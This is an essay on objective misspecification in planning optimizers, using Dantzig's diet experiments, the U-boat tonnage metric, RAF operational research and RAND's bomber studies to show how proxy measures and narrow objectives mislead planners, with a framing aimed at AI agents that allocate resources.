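# Planning optimizers and objective misspecification: military and state cases, and what they imply for AI agents that allocate resources

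## What a planning optimizer does and how its objective can be wrong

A planning optimizer is a computer program or staff procedure that compares possible ways of dividing scarce resources and picks the one that scores best on a stated objective. Armed forces have used such methods since the late 1940s to schedule aircraft, crews and supplies, and oil companies and airlines adopted them in later decades. All of these uses depend on the stated objective matching what the planners want. When the two differ, which is called objective misspecification, a plan that scores better can serve its purpose worse. Military and state planners have sometimes made this mistake and sometimes avoided it, and their experience bears on how far to trust budgets, stocks and staff to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

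### Objectives, constraints and shadow prices

An optimization problem starts from a set of choices, such as how much of each food to buy. The *objective function* is the quantity the optimizer maximizes or minimizes, for instance the total cost. A *constraint* is a limit that every acceptable plan must meet, such as a budget or a minimum number of calories. If the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the quantities the planner chooses, the problem is a *linear program*, in which doubling the number of flights, for example, doubles both the cargo delivered and the fuel burned.

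NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* has a small example with three foods. Corn costs 18 cents a serving, milk 23 cents and bread 5 cents, and the day's food must supply set amounts of calories and vitamin A. With a cap of ten servings on each food, and with c, m and b standing for the servings of corn, milk and bread, the whole problem fits on a few lines:

```
minimize     0.18c + 0.23m + 0.05b              (cost in dollars)
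subject to   2,000 ≤ 72c + 121m + 65b ≤ 2,250   (calories)
             5,000 ≤ 107c + 500m ≤ 50,000       (vitamin A)
             0 ≤ c, m, b ≤ 10                   (servings)
```

The cheapest solution is ten servings of milk, ten of bread and just under two of corn, at $3.15 a day. Bread is the cheapest source of calories and milk the next cheapest, so the solution includes the maximum allowed servings of both, and corn supplies the remaining 140 calories.

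A *shadow price* is the gain in the objective from one more unit of a scarce resource. Here the scarce resource is permission to eat bread. An eleventh serving would cost 5 cents and replace about 16 cents' worth of corn, so the shadow price of the bread cap is about 11 cents. The vitamin A minimum has a shadow price of zero because the milk and corn already exceed it, so relaxing it would save nothing. Shadow prices can show a planner whether an extra runway or an extra truck would help more, but any fault in the objective carries over to them. The objective here counts only money, so the 11 cents doesn't reflect whether anyone wants an eleventh serving of bread.

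### Military plans without a stated goal

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was one of two people who independently worked out this kind of problem. He came to it in 1938 while advising a plywood trust. According to his Nobel Prize autobiography, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, he soon found that many other economic problems had the same mathematical form. He set out the method in Leningrad in 1939. Soviet planners neglected the proposal, and Western researchers learned of it only around 1959.

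George Dantzig, an American mathematician, planned for the Army Air Forces with desk calculators during the Second World War. In 1946 colleagues at the Pentagon challenged him to find a faster way to compute a schedule of deployments, training and supply. By the end of that year he had a model of what each activity consumed and produced, but the model contained no goal. Dantzig (1981) wrote in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that a large number of ad hoc ground rules from people in authority took the place of a goal.

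Planners relied on rules drawn from senior officers' experience because there were too many possible plans to compare. Assigning 70 men to 70 jobs, for example, allows more than 10<sup>100</sup> arrangements. But the rules came to replace the purpose they were meant to serve. Dantzig wrote that a commander asked for the goal would say it was to win the war. Pressed further, a Navy man would say it was to build battleships, while an Air Force general would want a great fleet of bombers. Each of those means would then generate its own rules. Dantzig was blunter in a 1984 conversation that Albers and Reid published as *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (1986). He said that planners paid lip service to the goal, and that he could never find "any direct relationship between the stated goal and the actions".

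Dantzig had an interest in this version of events because it enlarges his own contribution, but his colleague Marshall Wood described much the same thing at the time. Wood reported in the Air University Quarterly Review (1949) that turning a war plan into a peacetime program and budget took over two years. When the budget came back smaller than the plan assumed, nobody had time to redo the work, so the Air Force drew up its programs and budgets "largely independent of strategic guidance".

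In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective function. The concept already existed. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024), a memoir by a former student, says his advance was to bring it into military planning, where it was new. That summer Dantzig also devised the *simplex method* for solving linear programs. The acceptable plans form a many-sided solid, and if a best plan exists, at least one lies at a corner. The method moves along the edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner improves the score.

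When Dantzig presented linear programming to a meeting of economists in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected to the restriction to weighted sums, saying that the world is nonlinear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method if, and only if, their problem satisfied its axioms. Dantzig later conceded that the world is nonlinear, but argued that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations in practical planning.

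The Air Force group took the name Project SCOOP, for Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs. Wood illustrated its approach with a model of the Berlin airlift, which supplied West Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948–49. In his illustrative figures, 10,000 flights over three months deliver 95,000 tons, occupy one runway, wear out or wreck 5 of 44 aircraft, and cost $8.7 million. Other activities in the model train crews or build runways. Because the model has more activities than kinds of resource, many plans fit the same resources, and the planner needs a way to choose among them. Wood suggested maximizing the tons of bombs on the target, minimizing the cost of dropping a given quantity of bombs, or, for Berlin, maximizing the tonnage flown in. He rightly called these "crude examples". Tons of bombs are a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for damage to the enemy's ability to fight,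 and tons of cargo are a proxy for keeping a city alive.

SCOOP optimized less than its name suggests. According to recollections in *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007), published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, a computer first ran the simplex method in 1951, on an Air Force deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. The run took 18 hours. For its very large plans, with some 900,000 variables, the project used "triangular" models, in which each quantity is calculated from earlier ones. These models quickly gave the consequences of a plan, which the Air Force badly needed, but each had only one solution, so there were no alternatives for an objective function to rank.

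### The cheapest adequate diet

The first practical problem solved with the simplex method was finding the cheapest adequate diet. The economist George Stigler had published an estimate of that minimum cost in 1945, using the prices of 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, including calories, protein and several vitamins. He knew of no direct way to find the minimum, so he eliminated foods that were worse on every count than some combination of others, then experimented with the rest. The diet he found cost $39.93 a year at August 1939 prices and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a blog post, recounts this history and quotes Stigler and Dantzig at length.

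In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks at the National Bureau of Standards solved the problem with the simplex method, using hand-operated calculators. They took about 120 man-days to find the exact minimum, $39.69, which replaced the evaporated milk in Stigler's diet with beef liver. Stigler's diet cost 24 cents more, a difference of 0.6 percent.

Both menus are short, as is typical when a linear program doesn't explicitly require variety. If a program with nine requirements has a best plan, it has one that uses at most nine foods, however many are available.

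Stigler wrote of his minimum-cost diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much, which he attributed to their allowances for palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He still thought it worth knowing what physical need alone would cost, and that is a fair use of a narrow objective. But leaving out what people like about food changed the answer by a factor of two or three, far more than the 24 cents a year added by imperfect optimization.

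### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the Air Force, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a linear program choose his meals. Cost no longer mattered to him, and he thought the trouble with a diet was hunger, so his objective was to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer and told his wife Anne to cook whatever the program chose.

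The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig traced this to his data source, which listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so every gallon counted as solid food. He decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list.

The next day's menu contained 200 bouillon cubes, although this time every entry in the table was correct. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and found it so salty that he had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements included no maximum for salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, and by his account that was how upper bounds on individual variables entered linear programming.

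The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that her husband would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With bran capped, the following menu was almost the same but had two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran, since the two foods apparently had similar nutritional contents. Anne then took over. She had been reading the menus and thought some of the ideas in them were good, and she put her husband on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

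Dantzig published this story in 1990, nearly forty years after the event, and told it humorously, so the exact quantities may be exaggerated, but the mechanism does not depend on them. A cap removes one extreme plan, and the optimizer then moves to the best plan still allowed, which may be extreme in some other food. Each cap also covered only a problem that somebody had already noticed. The process ended because a person who understood the purpose of a meal read every menu before anyone had to live on it.

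### Five reasons why a plan can disappoint

The diet went wrong in more than one way, and larger plans do too. The objective may leave out something that people value, cover only one part of a larger system, or use too short a time horizon. The people whose work it measures may game it by raising the score without serving the measure's purpose. The data may also be wrong. The first three problems are misspecification in the strict sense, because a perfect optimizer with perfect data and honest staff would still choose a bad plan. Gaming and bad data can spoil a plan even when its objective is sound.

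The bouillon cubes are a case of omission, because Dantzig cared about not poisoning himself but nothing in the program reflected that. He could have fixed this by subtracting a penalty for salt from the objective or by adding a limit, and he chose the limit. Since either fix would work, a missing constraint counts here as a fault in the objective. Textbooks give little help in finding such gaps. The lecture notes *Efficiency Is the Enemy* point out that a standard text begins with the objective function already written down and doesn't explain how to derive it from a real problem.

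The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization*, an essay critical of the whole approach, argues that optimizers tend to dismiss whatever lies outside the objective as a side effect, and that some of what people value most, such as social peace or kindness, can't be expressed as a number. This is a real limit, but it matters less where a planner can protect what the objective omits with a constraint. The essay itself suggests strict limits on inequality, even with some loss of efficiency.

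Wood thought it would be "of little use" to test the Air Force's requirements alone against the capacity of the whole country, because the Army and Navy would be drawing on the same industry and manpower. The best plan for the Air Force could be impossible to carry out alongside the other two services' plans. The battleships and bombers are examples of the same problem, since each was a sensible aim for one service but a doubtful one for the war. RAND's analysts later used the term *suboptimization* for choosing the best plan for one part of an organization by that part's own test.

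Wood's airlift model also shows how a short planning horizon can distort a plan. Building a runway in Berlin uses up 2,000 tons of the supplies flown in, and the runway opens three months later. If the objective is to maximize the tonnage supplied over a single three-month period, the best plan never builds a runway, because construction lowers that period's total and the benefit comes afterward. Over two periods, building can become the better choice, since one more runway can handle flights carrying up to 95,000 tons if there are enough aircraft and crews. Training involves a similar tradeoff, since crews who stay behind as instructors deliver nothing during the period, but in Wood's figures 67 of them train 1,000 new crews by the end of it.

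Gaming a measure requires people who know the measure and have something to gain from it. If an airlift depot is praised for the tonnage it ships, its staff can pack the same goods in heavier crates, and the reported tonnage rises while Berlin receives no more food. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once people or machines optimize for it. The measure was a good guide only under the conditions in which it was first observed, and optimizing for it changes those conditions. With machines, this can happen even when nobody cheats. Dry weight may well track fullness across ordinary meals, but the optimizer selected two pounds of bran, an amount at which dry weight was no longer a good guide to fullness.

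Wrong data account for the vinegar. Stigler acknowledged the same weakness in his own tables, where many nutritive values had never been measured and an Ontario apple had four times as much vitamin C as a Jonathan. We can tell a data fault from a misspecified objective by asking whether correct data would remove the problem. With its true water content, vinegar would lose nearly all its value as a filler and drop off the menu, but the 200 bouillon cubes would remain even if every entry in the food table were correct. Both faults appeared on the printout as an absurd quantity of an ordinary food. Dantzig identified the first by checking the table and the second by tasting the broth.

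## Choosing what to measure in the Battle of the Atlantic

The Battle of the Atlantic was the German submarine campaign of 1939–45 against the supply lines between North America and Britain. Planners on both sides had to check their objectives against losses at sea, whereas Dantzig could check his by tasting the broth. Neither side had the simplex method, so staff officers did the optimizing themselves. They chose a score, such as tonnage sunk or aircraft ready to fly, calculated it for the few options they had, and put their submarines, guns and aircraft where the score was best.

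### Tonnage per submarine per day

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, or U-boats, judged an area by the tonnage of merchant shipping that each boat sank there per day at sea. In January 1942, a month after the United States entered the war, he made the American east coast the focus of the campaign. The average for all boats rose from 209 tons per boat per day in January to 378 in February, 409 in March and 412 in April. He planned to keep the boats off America for as long as their daily tonnage there stayed high enough.

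Days at sea were a sensible measure of effort. On an average day in April, about 49 boats were at sea in the Atlantic, but only about ten had reached their operating areas. Because the figure included travel days, boats sent to a distant coast had to sink enough there to make up for the time spent on the voyage.

The case for the rule is that Allied shipping was a single pool. If a tanker went down off Florida, the Allies could replace it with one from another route, so a loss anywhere reduced what the whole fleet could carry. On this view, Dönitz was right to send each boat wherever it could sink the most. In May 1942 he compared Axis sinkings with Allied shipbuilding. His experts expected the Allies to build only about 5 million tons of ships that year, but to be safe he assumed 8.2 million. The Axis therefore had to sink about 700,000 tons a month to keep the Allied fleet from growing,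 and he believed that Germany, Italy and Japan together were already doing so. He also thought that a ship sunk in 1942 hurt the Allies more than one sunk in 1943, which was another reason to send boats wherever they could sink the most at the time.

American defences were weak. On 12 April 1942, Dönitz noted in his command's war diary, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1942), that American crews were careless and inexperienced, and that several escorts had found a U-boat but left without attacking it. Patrols had increased, but the U-boats were still as successful as before. He also saw a benefit that the tonnage figure left out: if his boats attacked a longer stretch of coast, the Americans would have to spread their escorts more thinly. By 15 April, after three months, his commanders had reported sinking 229 ships totalling 1.52 million tons in the North Atlantic, and he decided to keep the boats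 there.

Meanwhile, the convoys to Britain sailed with little interference. Radio intelligence had shown for months that the convoys kept mainly to the shortest route between Newfoundland and the waters north of Ireland. The diary's instalment for early May, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1942), records that the boats had left them alone because "operation in the American area was more worthwhile".

The case against the rule begins with the campaign's aim, which was to knock Britain out of the war. Tonnage was only a proxy for that. A gross registered ton is 100 cubic feet of enclosed space in a ship, so an empty freighter counts as much as a full one of the same size. The 6,692-ton Brazilian steamer that U 162 sank on 1 May counted as much as a ship of the same size carrying food to Liverpool. A ship lost on its way to Britain took its cargo down with it, but a ship lost off Florida hurt Britain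 only if the Allies replaced it with one from the British routes, and they could cut less urgent trade first. The pool argument therefore holds only to the extent that the Allies spread their losses evenly. It still has some force, because many of the ships off America were tankers and the whole Allied war effort needed oil. Of the six ships that U 123 reported in mid-April, four were full tankers.

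Dönitz sometimes overrode the score. On 1 May U 576 sighted seven troop transports escorted by an aircraft carrier, a battleship and many destroyers. The other boats in a position to attack were 600 to 1,000 sea miles away and the chances were poor, but he ordered four of them into a patrol line "in view of the valuable targets". They searched until the evening of 4 May and found nothing. Two days later he planned to sweep the North Atlantic convoy route with eight boats that had just left port, and to send them on to America if they had no luck. Such a sweep had some value even by his own measure, because he knew an area's yield only while boats were hunting in it. If he had always chosen the best known area, he would never have learned that the convoy route had become better.

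Dönitz also used the score to estimate how much tonnage went unsunk because of other people's orders. About 20 U-boats were based in Norway, with some ten of them at sea at any time. At 400 tons per boat per day, he reckoned, those ten would have sunk 120,000 tons a month in the Atlantic. This estimate resembles a shadow price, but it uses the average yield per boat, and ten more boats might have found fewer targets each than the boats already there. It also left out the value of whatever the boats were guarding in Norway.

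His data also had errors, because commanders radioed their own results and often judged a ship's size from its type. In mid-April one of them reported the tanker *Schehezerade* at 12,500 tons, and a day later another put a tanker of the same type at 8,482. Accurate tonnage figures would have removed this error, but they still would not have accounted for a ship's cargo or route.

Historians have argued mainly about how close the U-boat campaign as a whole came to success. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had advised the British forces, judged after the war that the U-boats came close to cutting the Atlantic supply line in late 1942 or early 1943. The historian Clay Blair concluded in 1998 that they never came close. Watts (2017) compares the two judgments in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* and agrees with Blair.

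Dönitz's figures support Blair's view. He expected the Allies to build 10.4 million tons in 1943, or nearly 870,000 tons a month. In November 1942, when losses to U-boats peaked and the boats had returned to the convoy routes, the Allies lost about 800,000 tons to all causes. If Blair is right, a better objective might have made the U-boats more dangerous to Britain, but it probably wouldn't have won the campaign, because there were too few of them. Watts adds that most accounts still measure the campaign by tonnage sunk and U-boats lost, and that these totals do little to explain why the Allies won.

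### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, air attacks seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so some ships got anti-aircraft guns and crews. But the guns were expensive and badly needed elsewhere, and merchant ships had little time to train gunners. Officials argued for nearly a year about whether to keep arming the ships. When analysts reviewed the reports of attacks, they found that the gunners had shot down the attacker in only about 4 percent of cases, which made the guns look like a waste.

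The analysts reconsidered and decided that they had counted the wrong thing. The guns were there to protect the ship, and a pilot under fire may aim badly even if he is unharmed. They therefore compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had not. In both low-level and dive-bombing attacks, bombing was considerably less accurate against the ships that fired. By this comparison, the guns more than halved a ship's chance of being sunk. This settled the argument, because the ships saved were worth more than the guns cost.

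The comparison was flawed because the ships that did not fire included some that had guns. A crew caught by surprise neither shoots nor takes evasive action, so surprise would have raised the losses in that group and made the guns look more effective than they were. Surprise would have had to be common to explain a halving of the losses, though, so the decision was probably right. The study covered only merchant ships and did not measure what the guns might have saved at the ports and army units that went without them.

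Judging equipment by the ships it saved could also show that it was not worth its cost. Early in the Atlantic campaign the Allies fitted about 600 merchant ships with nets, which hung from booms to catch torpedoes. The nets could stop 85 percent of one German torpedo type and 20 percent of another, and they covered three-quarters of the ship. With the usual mix of torpedoes, that meant 44 percent protection in theory. U-boats later torpedoed 25 of these ships, of which 12 did not have their nets out and ten did. Analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. The programme had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes were worth, not counting maintenance or the time and fuel lost because the nets slowed ships down. The analysts recommended fitting no more. Ten ships are a small sample, but the benefit would have had to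 double to cover the initial cost.

### Where to send the patrol aircraft

Ships saved could also serve as a common unit for quite different operations. In the second half of 1942, aircraft based in Britain could escort convoys, bomb the U-boats' bases on the French coast, or patrol the Bay of Biscay, which most U-boats crossed on their way to and from the Atlantic. Analysts estimated what a hundred sorties, or single flights by one aircraft, achieved in each case:

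| Use of 100 sorties | Ships saved |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under attack or threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The two escort figures differ by a factor of ten because convoys were under attack or threat only about a tenth of the time. The bombing figure comes from some 1,100 sorties against the bases, which sank no submarines but delayed repairs and so kept U-boats from about 15 boat-months at sea. The average boat on patrol was sinking 0.8 ships a month, so the raids had saved about 12 ships. For the Bay patrols, the analysts counted each U-boat sunk as six to eight ships saved and added one ship for the delays that a hundred sorties caused.

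The table does not mean that every aircraft should have gone to threatened convoys, because the number of those convoys was limited. The analysts would have sent the first few aircraft there and some of the next to the Bay. They also noted that heavy bombers could occasionally be spared to bomb the bases but couldn't escort convoys, so ending the raids would not have freed any aircraft for that work. Like Dönitz, the analysts counted ships without considering what they carried. That mattered less here, since the aircraft were protecting the traffic around Britain in any case.

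In one patrol region, a simpler measure, total sightings, nearly led planners to fly even more near the coast, where their aircraft found far more U-boats than farther out. But three-quarters of the flying was already in the zone nearest the shore, and less than 1 percent was in the outermost zone, which produced ten times as many sightings per hour flown. Analysts calculated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month outward would roughly double the region's sightings, provided that the U-boats behaved as before.

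Once aircraft appeared in the outer zone more often, the U-boats there grew wary and the yield of sightings fell to about three times the inshore figure. It was still worth moving some of the flying, though not as much as the first calculation suggested. A patrol also did its job when it frightened a U-boat away from a shipping lane, even though this added nothing to the count of sightings, just as a ship's gun can spoil a bomber's aim without hitting it. The U-boats had probably stayed away from the coast, or stayed underwater near it, because so many aircraft were there.

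### Aircraft kept ready to fly

Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted U-boats, was short of suitable aircraft and wanted more flying from those it had. Its squadrons aimed for high *serviceability*, the share of aircraft fit to take off. The Command asked its scientists how to reduce maintenance. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), describes their work, which the physicist E. J. Williams began in 1942 and the biologist C. Gordon later led. The scientists recorded how long each aircraft spent in the air, under maintenance, waiting for spare parts, and ready but idle. In November 1942 they reported that a squadron could reach its maximum effort only at the "right, not necessarily high, level of serviceability".

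Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a squadron has 20 aircraft and that each patrol leads to three days of work in the hangar. The number of aircraft in the hangar is then three times the number of patrols per day:

```
aircraft in the hangar = patrols per day × days of work per patrol
```

If the commander wants 15 of the 20 aircraft ready at all times, only five can be in the hangar, and the squadron can fly five patrols every three days. If the mechanics can work on ten aircraft at once, half their capacity is wasted. Flying ten patrols every three days would keep all the mechanics busy and double the squadron's flying. Its serviceability would fall from 75 to 50 percent, so it would look worse by the old measure. Any more patrols would only create a queue outside the hangar. The easiest way to keep aircraft ready is not to fly them, so a commander with a high target has a reason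 to keep them on the ground, even if he has no wish to cheat.

If a squadron has ready aircraft standing idle in good weather, one more aircraft adds nothing, so its shadow price is zero. Once aircraft are waiting for mechanics, mechanics are the scarce resource, and one more would add flying hours. The scientists used this queue to tell when mechanics had become the limit. They had No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley aircraft, fly routine patrols against U-boats whenever the weather allowed. They then added one sortie per day of fit weather until there was always one aircraft waiting for a mechanic. A single observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour. The scientists also tracked the mechanics' work, because one overworked trade can hold up an aircraft while other mechanics stand idle.

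In the best three months of the five-month trial, the squadron flew 61 percent more per aircraft than its previous maximum, and 79 percent more than the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period. The Air Ministry attributes most of the gain to the planning of the flying, since the maintenance organization hardly changed apart from being kept busy. The trial had no comparison squadron, and using only the best three months somewhat overstates the gain. But the comparison is with earlier maximums, which are harder to beat than ordinary months.

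The same reasoning applied to assigning mechanics. The Command had staffed squadrons according to how many aircraft they had, but a squadron that flies 1,752 hours a month needs about twice as much technical work as one with the same number of aircraft that flies 876. The scientists therefore proposed planning the flying first and working out the staff from that. They then helped design a system to set targets and staffing for every squadron, whatever aircraft it flew.

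High serviceability is a sensible aim for fighter squadrons that wait for enemy raids, because the enemy chooses the hour and many aircraft must be ready at once. But Coastal Command's patrols were mostly routine, and an aircraft that stood ready through a fine day found no U-boats. Flying hours were a better proxy for this work, but an hour in the crowded inshore zone counted as much as an hour in the outer zone, where sightings were ten times as frequent.

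Flying hours were also a poor basis for measuring safety. The Air Ministry measured accidents per hour flown, although many accidents happen during takeoff or landing. It gives an imaginary case with one takeoff or landing accident per 100 flights and one accident en route per 1,000 hours. In that case, 1,000 hours of five-hour flights would include three accidents, and 1,000 hours of ten-hour flights only two, although flying would be no safer. Longer flights probably explain part of the fall in the RAF's accident rates during the war.

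### Why the analysts could correct the measure

The British called this kind of work *operational research*, the scientific study of military operations while they are going on. The American physicist Philip Morse led a similar group for the US Navy. In remarks quoted by HistoryNet, he said flyers couldn't rely on their own experience because an antisubmarine aircraft's crew might attack at most one U-boat in the entire war. Only someone who collected all the crews' reports could work out which tactics succeeded.

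It helped that the people involved agreed on the aim. Nobody at Coastal Command wanted serviceable aircraft for their own sake, so once the scientists had shown that high serviceability limited flying, there was little reason to defend it as a goal. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, saw this as typical of wartime studies. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955) argued that they dealt with few variables and could usually rely on an obvious criterion, unlike RAND's postwar studies of bombers and air bases. His example is the choice of a formation for bombers attacking Germany. The aircraft, bombs and targets were given, so an analyst could minimize losses for a given amount of destruction or maximize destruction for given losses, and either would lead to the same choice.

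Hitch makes the wartime criteria sound easier than they were. Protecting the ship was an obvious aim for a ship's gun, but officials spent most of a year arguing about the programme before anyone counted the ships. The wartime analysts could find out quickly that a criterion was wrong, because attack reports came in continually and a change in patrol flying could show up in the next months' sightings. Dönitz had monthly results too, but they measured how much tonnage his boats were sinking, not how much food and fuel was reaching Britain. Fast results helped the British because some of them, such as whether a ship survived, were close to the real aim.

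The effects were also large, so rough data were good enough to show which choice was better. American naval analysts wrote of "hemibel thinking", where a hemibel is a factor of about three. They first estimated an operation's performance only to within that factor and compared it with what was theoretically possible, because removing a single bottleneck often improved results threefold or more.

Finally, the scientists could discuss a doubtful measure with the people who had set it. The Air Ministry stresses that they worked inside each Command's headquarters and that many of their results came from teamwork with staff officers. But when a new section studied maintenance at Transport Command in 1944, senior officers feared that it was overstepping its advisory role, although technical officers greatly appreciated its reports.

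## RAND's bomber and air base studies

RAND began just after the Second World War as an Air Force project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, set up to recommend weapons and methods for intercontinental air war. The Air Force would have to keep the resulting bombers and bases for ten or fifteen years, and its analysts no longer had the clear objectives and steady attack reports of wartime. RAND called the new work *systems analysis*. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a draft based on a RAND course for Air Force audiences, Kahn and Mann (1957) warned that in such work "competent, honest people often don't do very well".

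Two of RAND's studies of nuclear bombing scored a force by the damage it would do to Soviet industry. The Air Force rejected the first but adopted the second.

### Paxson's bomber study

Edwin Paxson, a mathematician who had done operational research for the American bomber force in wartime England, took charge of RAND's bombing study in 1947. He and several of RAND's leaders hoped to build a mathematical science of war. They took their measure of success, "military worth", from the mathematician Warren Weaver, who understood it as the largest excess of return over cost.

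Watts recounts that the study kept growing. It took more than a hundred equations just to relate a bomber's shape, weight and engines to its performance. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade also modelled duels between bombers and fighters. Their model gave a fighter a 60 percent chance of a kill from a position where the actual rate in the Second World War had been 2 percent.

In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND what diameter a new atomic bomb should have, and RAND's director used the request to press Paxson for results. Paxson then narrowed the problem. He took as given a stock of fissile material and a sum of money to buy and run a bomber force for four years, and looked for the bombs and aircraft that would "maximize damage of an initial bombing strike". His report of March 1950 covered some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber and ranked the bombers by three ratios:

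- damage divided by the fixed cost, ignoring losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

All three ratios favoured a turboprop, an aircraft whose turbine engines drive propellers, flying without refuelling. It was slower than a jet but cheap and long-ranged, and it performed just well enough to bomb the Soviet Union's key industries once. The first two ratios pointed to a bomber of about 107,000 pounds and the third to one of about 170,000. The study therefore considered crew losses, although the first ratio ignored them. Counting them changed the recommended bomber's size but not its engine type, and Watts does not list them among the objections he reports.

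The strongest critic was General George Kenney of the Air University, the Air Force's centre for officer education. His staff argued that Paxson's result depended on a small budget, and that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money. They also objected that Paxson scored only one strike, so a bomber that came home added nothing to the score even though it could fly again. They expected a study of several strikes to favour the jet. Counting only one strike distorted the choice in the same way that a three-month horizon rules out building a runway in Wood's model of the Berlin airlift.

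The Air Force was also already committed to jets. In late 1948 it had ordered 87 B-47s, its first all-jet bombers, and settled on an all-jet design for the larger B-52. Some senior officers sympathized with cheap bombers while President Truman's budget for fiscal year 1950 held defence spending to $14.3 billion. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Defense Department's budget authority grew to over $47 billion for 1951 and over $60 billion for 1952.

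Watts thinks the Air Force was right and cites the B-52's long service as evidence. That is weak evidence about the choice of engine, since nobody built RAND's turboprop for comparison. It does show that a bomber can be given jobs that no one scored when choosing it, because the surviving B-52s now also carry conventional precision weapons. The staff's point about the budget is stronger, because if a larger budget would have reversed the recommendation, the recommendation was out of date within months.

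Better forecasts would have corrected the budget and Paxson's assumption that the United States would still have only atomic bombs in 1960, when it tested a hydrogen device in 1952. They would not have corrected the objective, which gave no value to a returning bomber or to a limited strike that persuaded Moscow to halt an offensive in Europe. RAND's managers gave up on a mathematical science of war in 1952.

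### The criterion problem

In January 1951 six RAND economists, including Hitch, drew a more general lesson in an internal paper called *What Is the Best System?*, which Watts quotes at length. They called the difficulty of choosing a score the *criterion problem*. Ideally, an analyst would count everything society gained from a bombing system and subtract everything it gave up, including lives and the other uses of the money, but the economists said nobody knew how to write such a function. They also warned against maximizing output per unit of a single input, since this usually wastes the others. For example, choosing a bomber for its damage per pound of aircraft lost might waste crews or uranium.

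Hitch made the warning public in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953). He wrote that calculating with the wrong criterion was "equivalent to answering the wrong questions". He complained that analysts usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind", or tried several and compromised among the results.

In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, his colleague Roland McKean (1953) explained the problem to an audience from outside RAND. He distinguished an organization's real aim, such as profit or national welfare, from the *proximate criterion*, his name for a proxy. He illustrated the danger with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who chases a speeding car and judges his own progress by how fast the gap is closing. When the driver accelerates, the policeman concludes that his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to see what is wrong.

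McKean's main example was a firm that makes industrial machinery and wants to find the best way to deliver parts to its customers. The firm's real aim is profit, but he gave three reasons why its analysts can never optimize completely.

The first is that they can compare only a few alternatives. If they weigh railway shipments against a fleet of trucks, they may overlook air freight. Listing every method of delivery would not be enough, because anything else the firm could buy, from bookkeepers to overhead cranes, competes for the same money. RAND's 1948 study of air defence, for example, had suggested that a first-class intelligence service would protect the country better than the same money spent on any conceivable defence system.

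Second, events outside the analysts' control can reverse the answer. Management might move the plant, or business might suddenly expand on the West Coast. Analysts can test only a few such possibilities. Paxson's budget was an assumption of this sort.

The third is that the criterion is always imperfect. Nobody can confidently trace how a delivery method affects sales and profits, so the firm settles for something like the lowest cost of delivering within 48 hours. That test ignores how often deliveries fail and whether the parts arrive damaged. Even expected profit would not be enough to choose a policy, because one might earn more this year, another more next year, and a third more in every year but with a greater risk of huge losses. The choice depends on how the managers feel about waiting and about risk, which the analysts don't know either. McKean concluded that some incomplete optimizations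 may give worse results than "flipping coins".

Suboptimization makes all this harder because each department of a large organization has its own test of success. A sales department can maximize sales per dollar of selling expense, and a foreman can minimize rejected parts, while the firm's profits fall. A government office may judge itself by licences granted per dollar or letters written per typist, and it has no profit figure to show the mistake.

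A department also tends to overlook costs and benefits that fall elsewhere. If the delivery department finds idle trucks in the yard, it may treat them as free, although another department could use them. McKean proposed charging for the trucks at their value in their best other use, which is in effect their shadow price. The department should also count the advertising value of trucks with the firm's name on them, even though the benefit goes to the sales staff.

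McKean generally wanted lower-level analysts to adopt the test that top managers would use if they had time to examine the problem themselves. Prices can sometimes encourage this. Soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance have a reason to take care of it, which suits the Defense Department. But McKean doubted that the department would like soldiers' choices if they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from that allowance.

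### Why ratios mislead

McKean thought the right test was gains minus costs, not gains divided by costs. Watts quotes an example McKean gave in 1964. One bombing system, already on hand, would destroy 10 targets and cost $1 billion. Another would destroy 200 targets and cost $50 billion. The first destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second only 4, so the ratio favours the first. McKean objected that such a system "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

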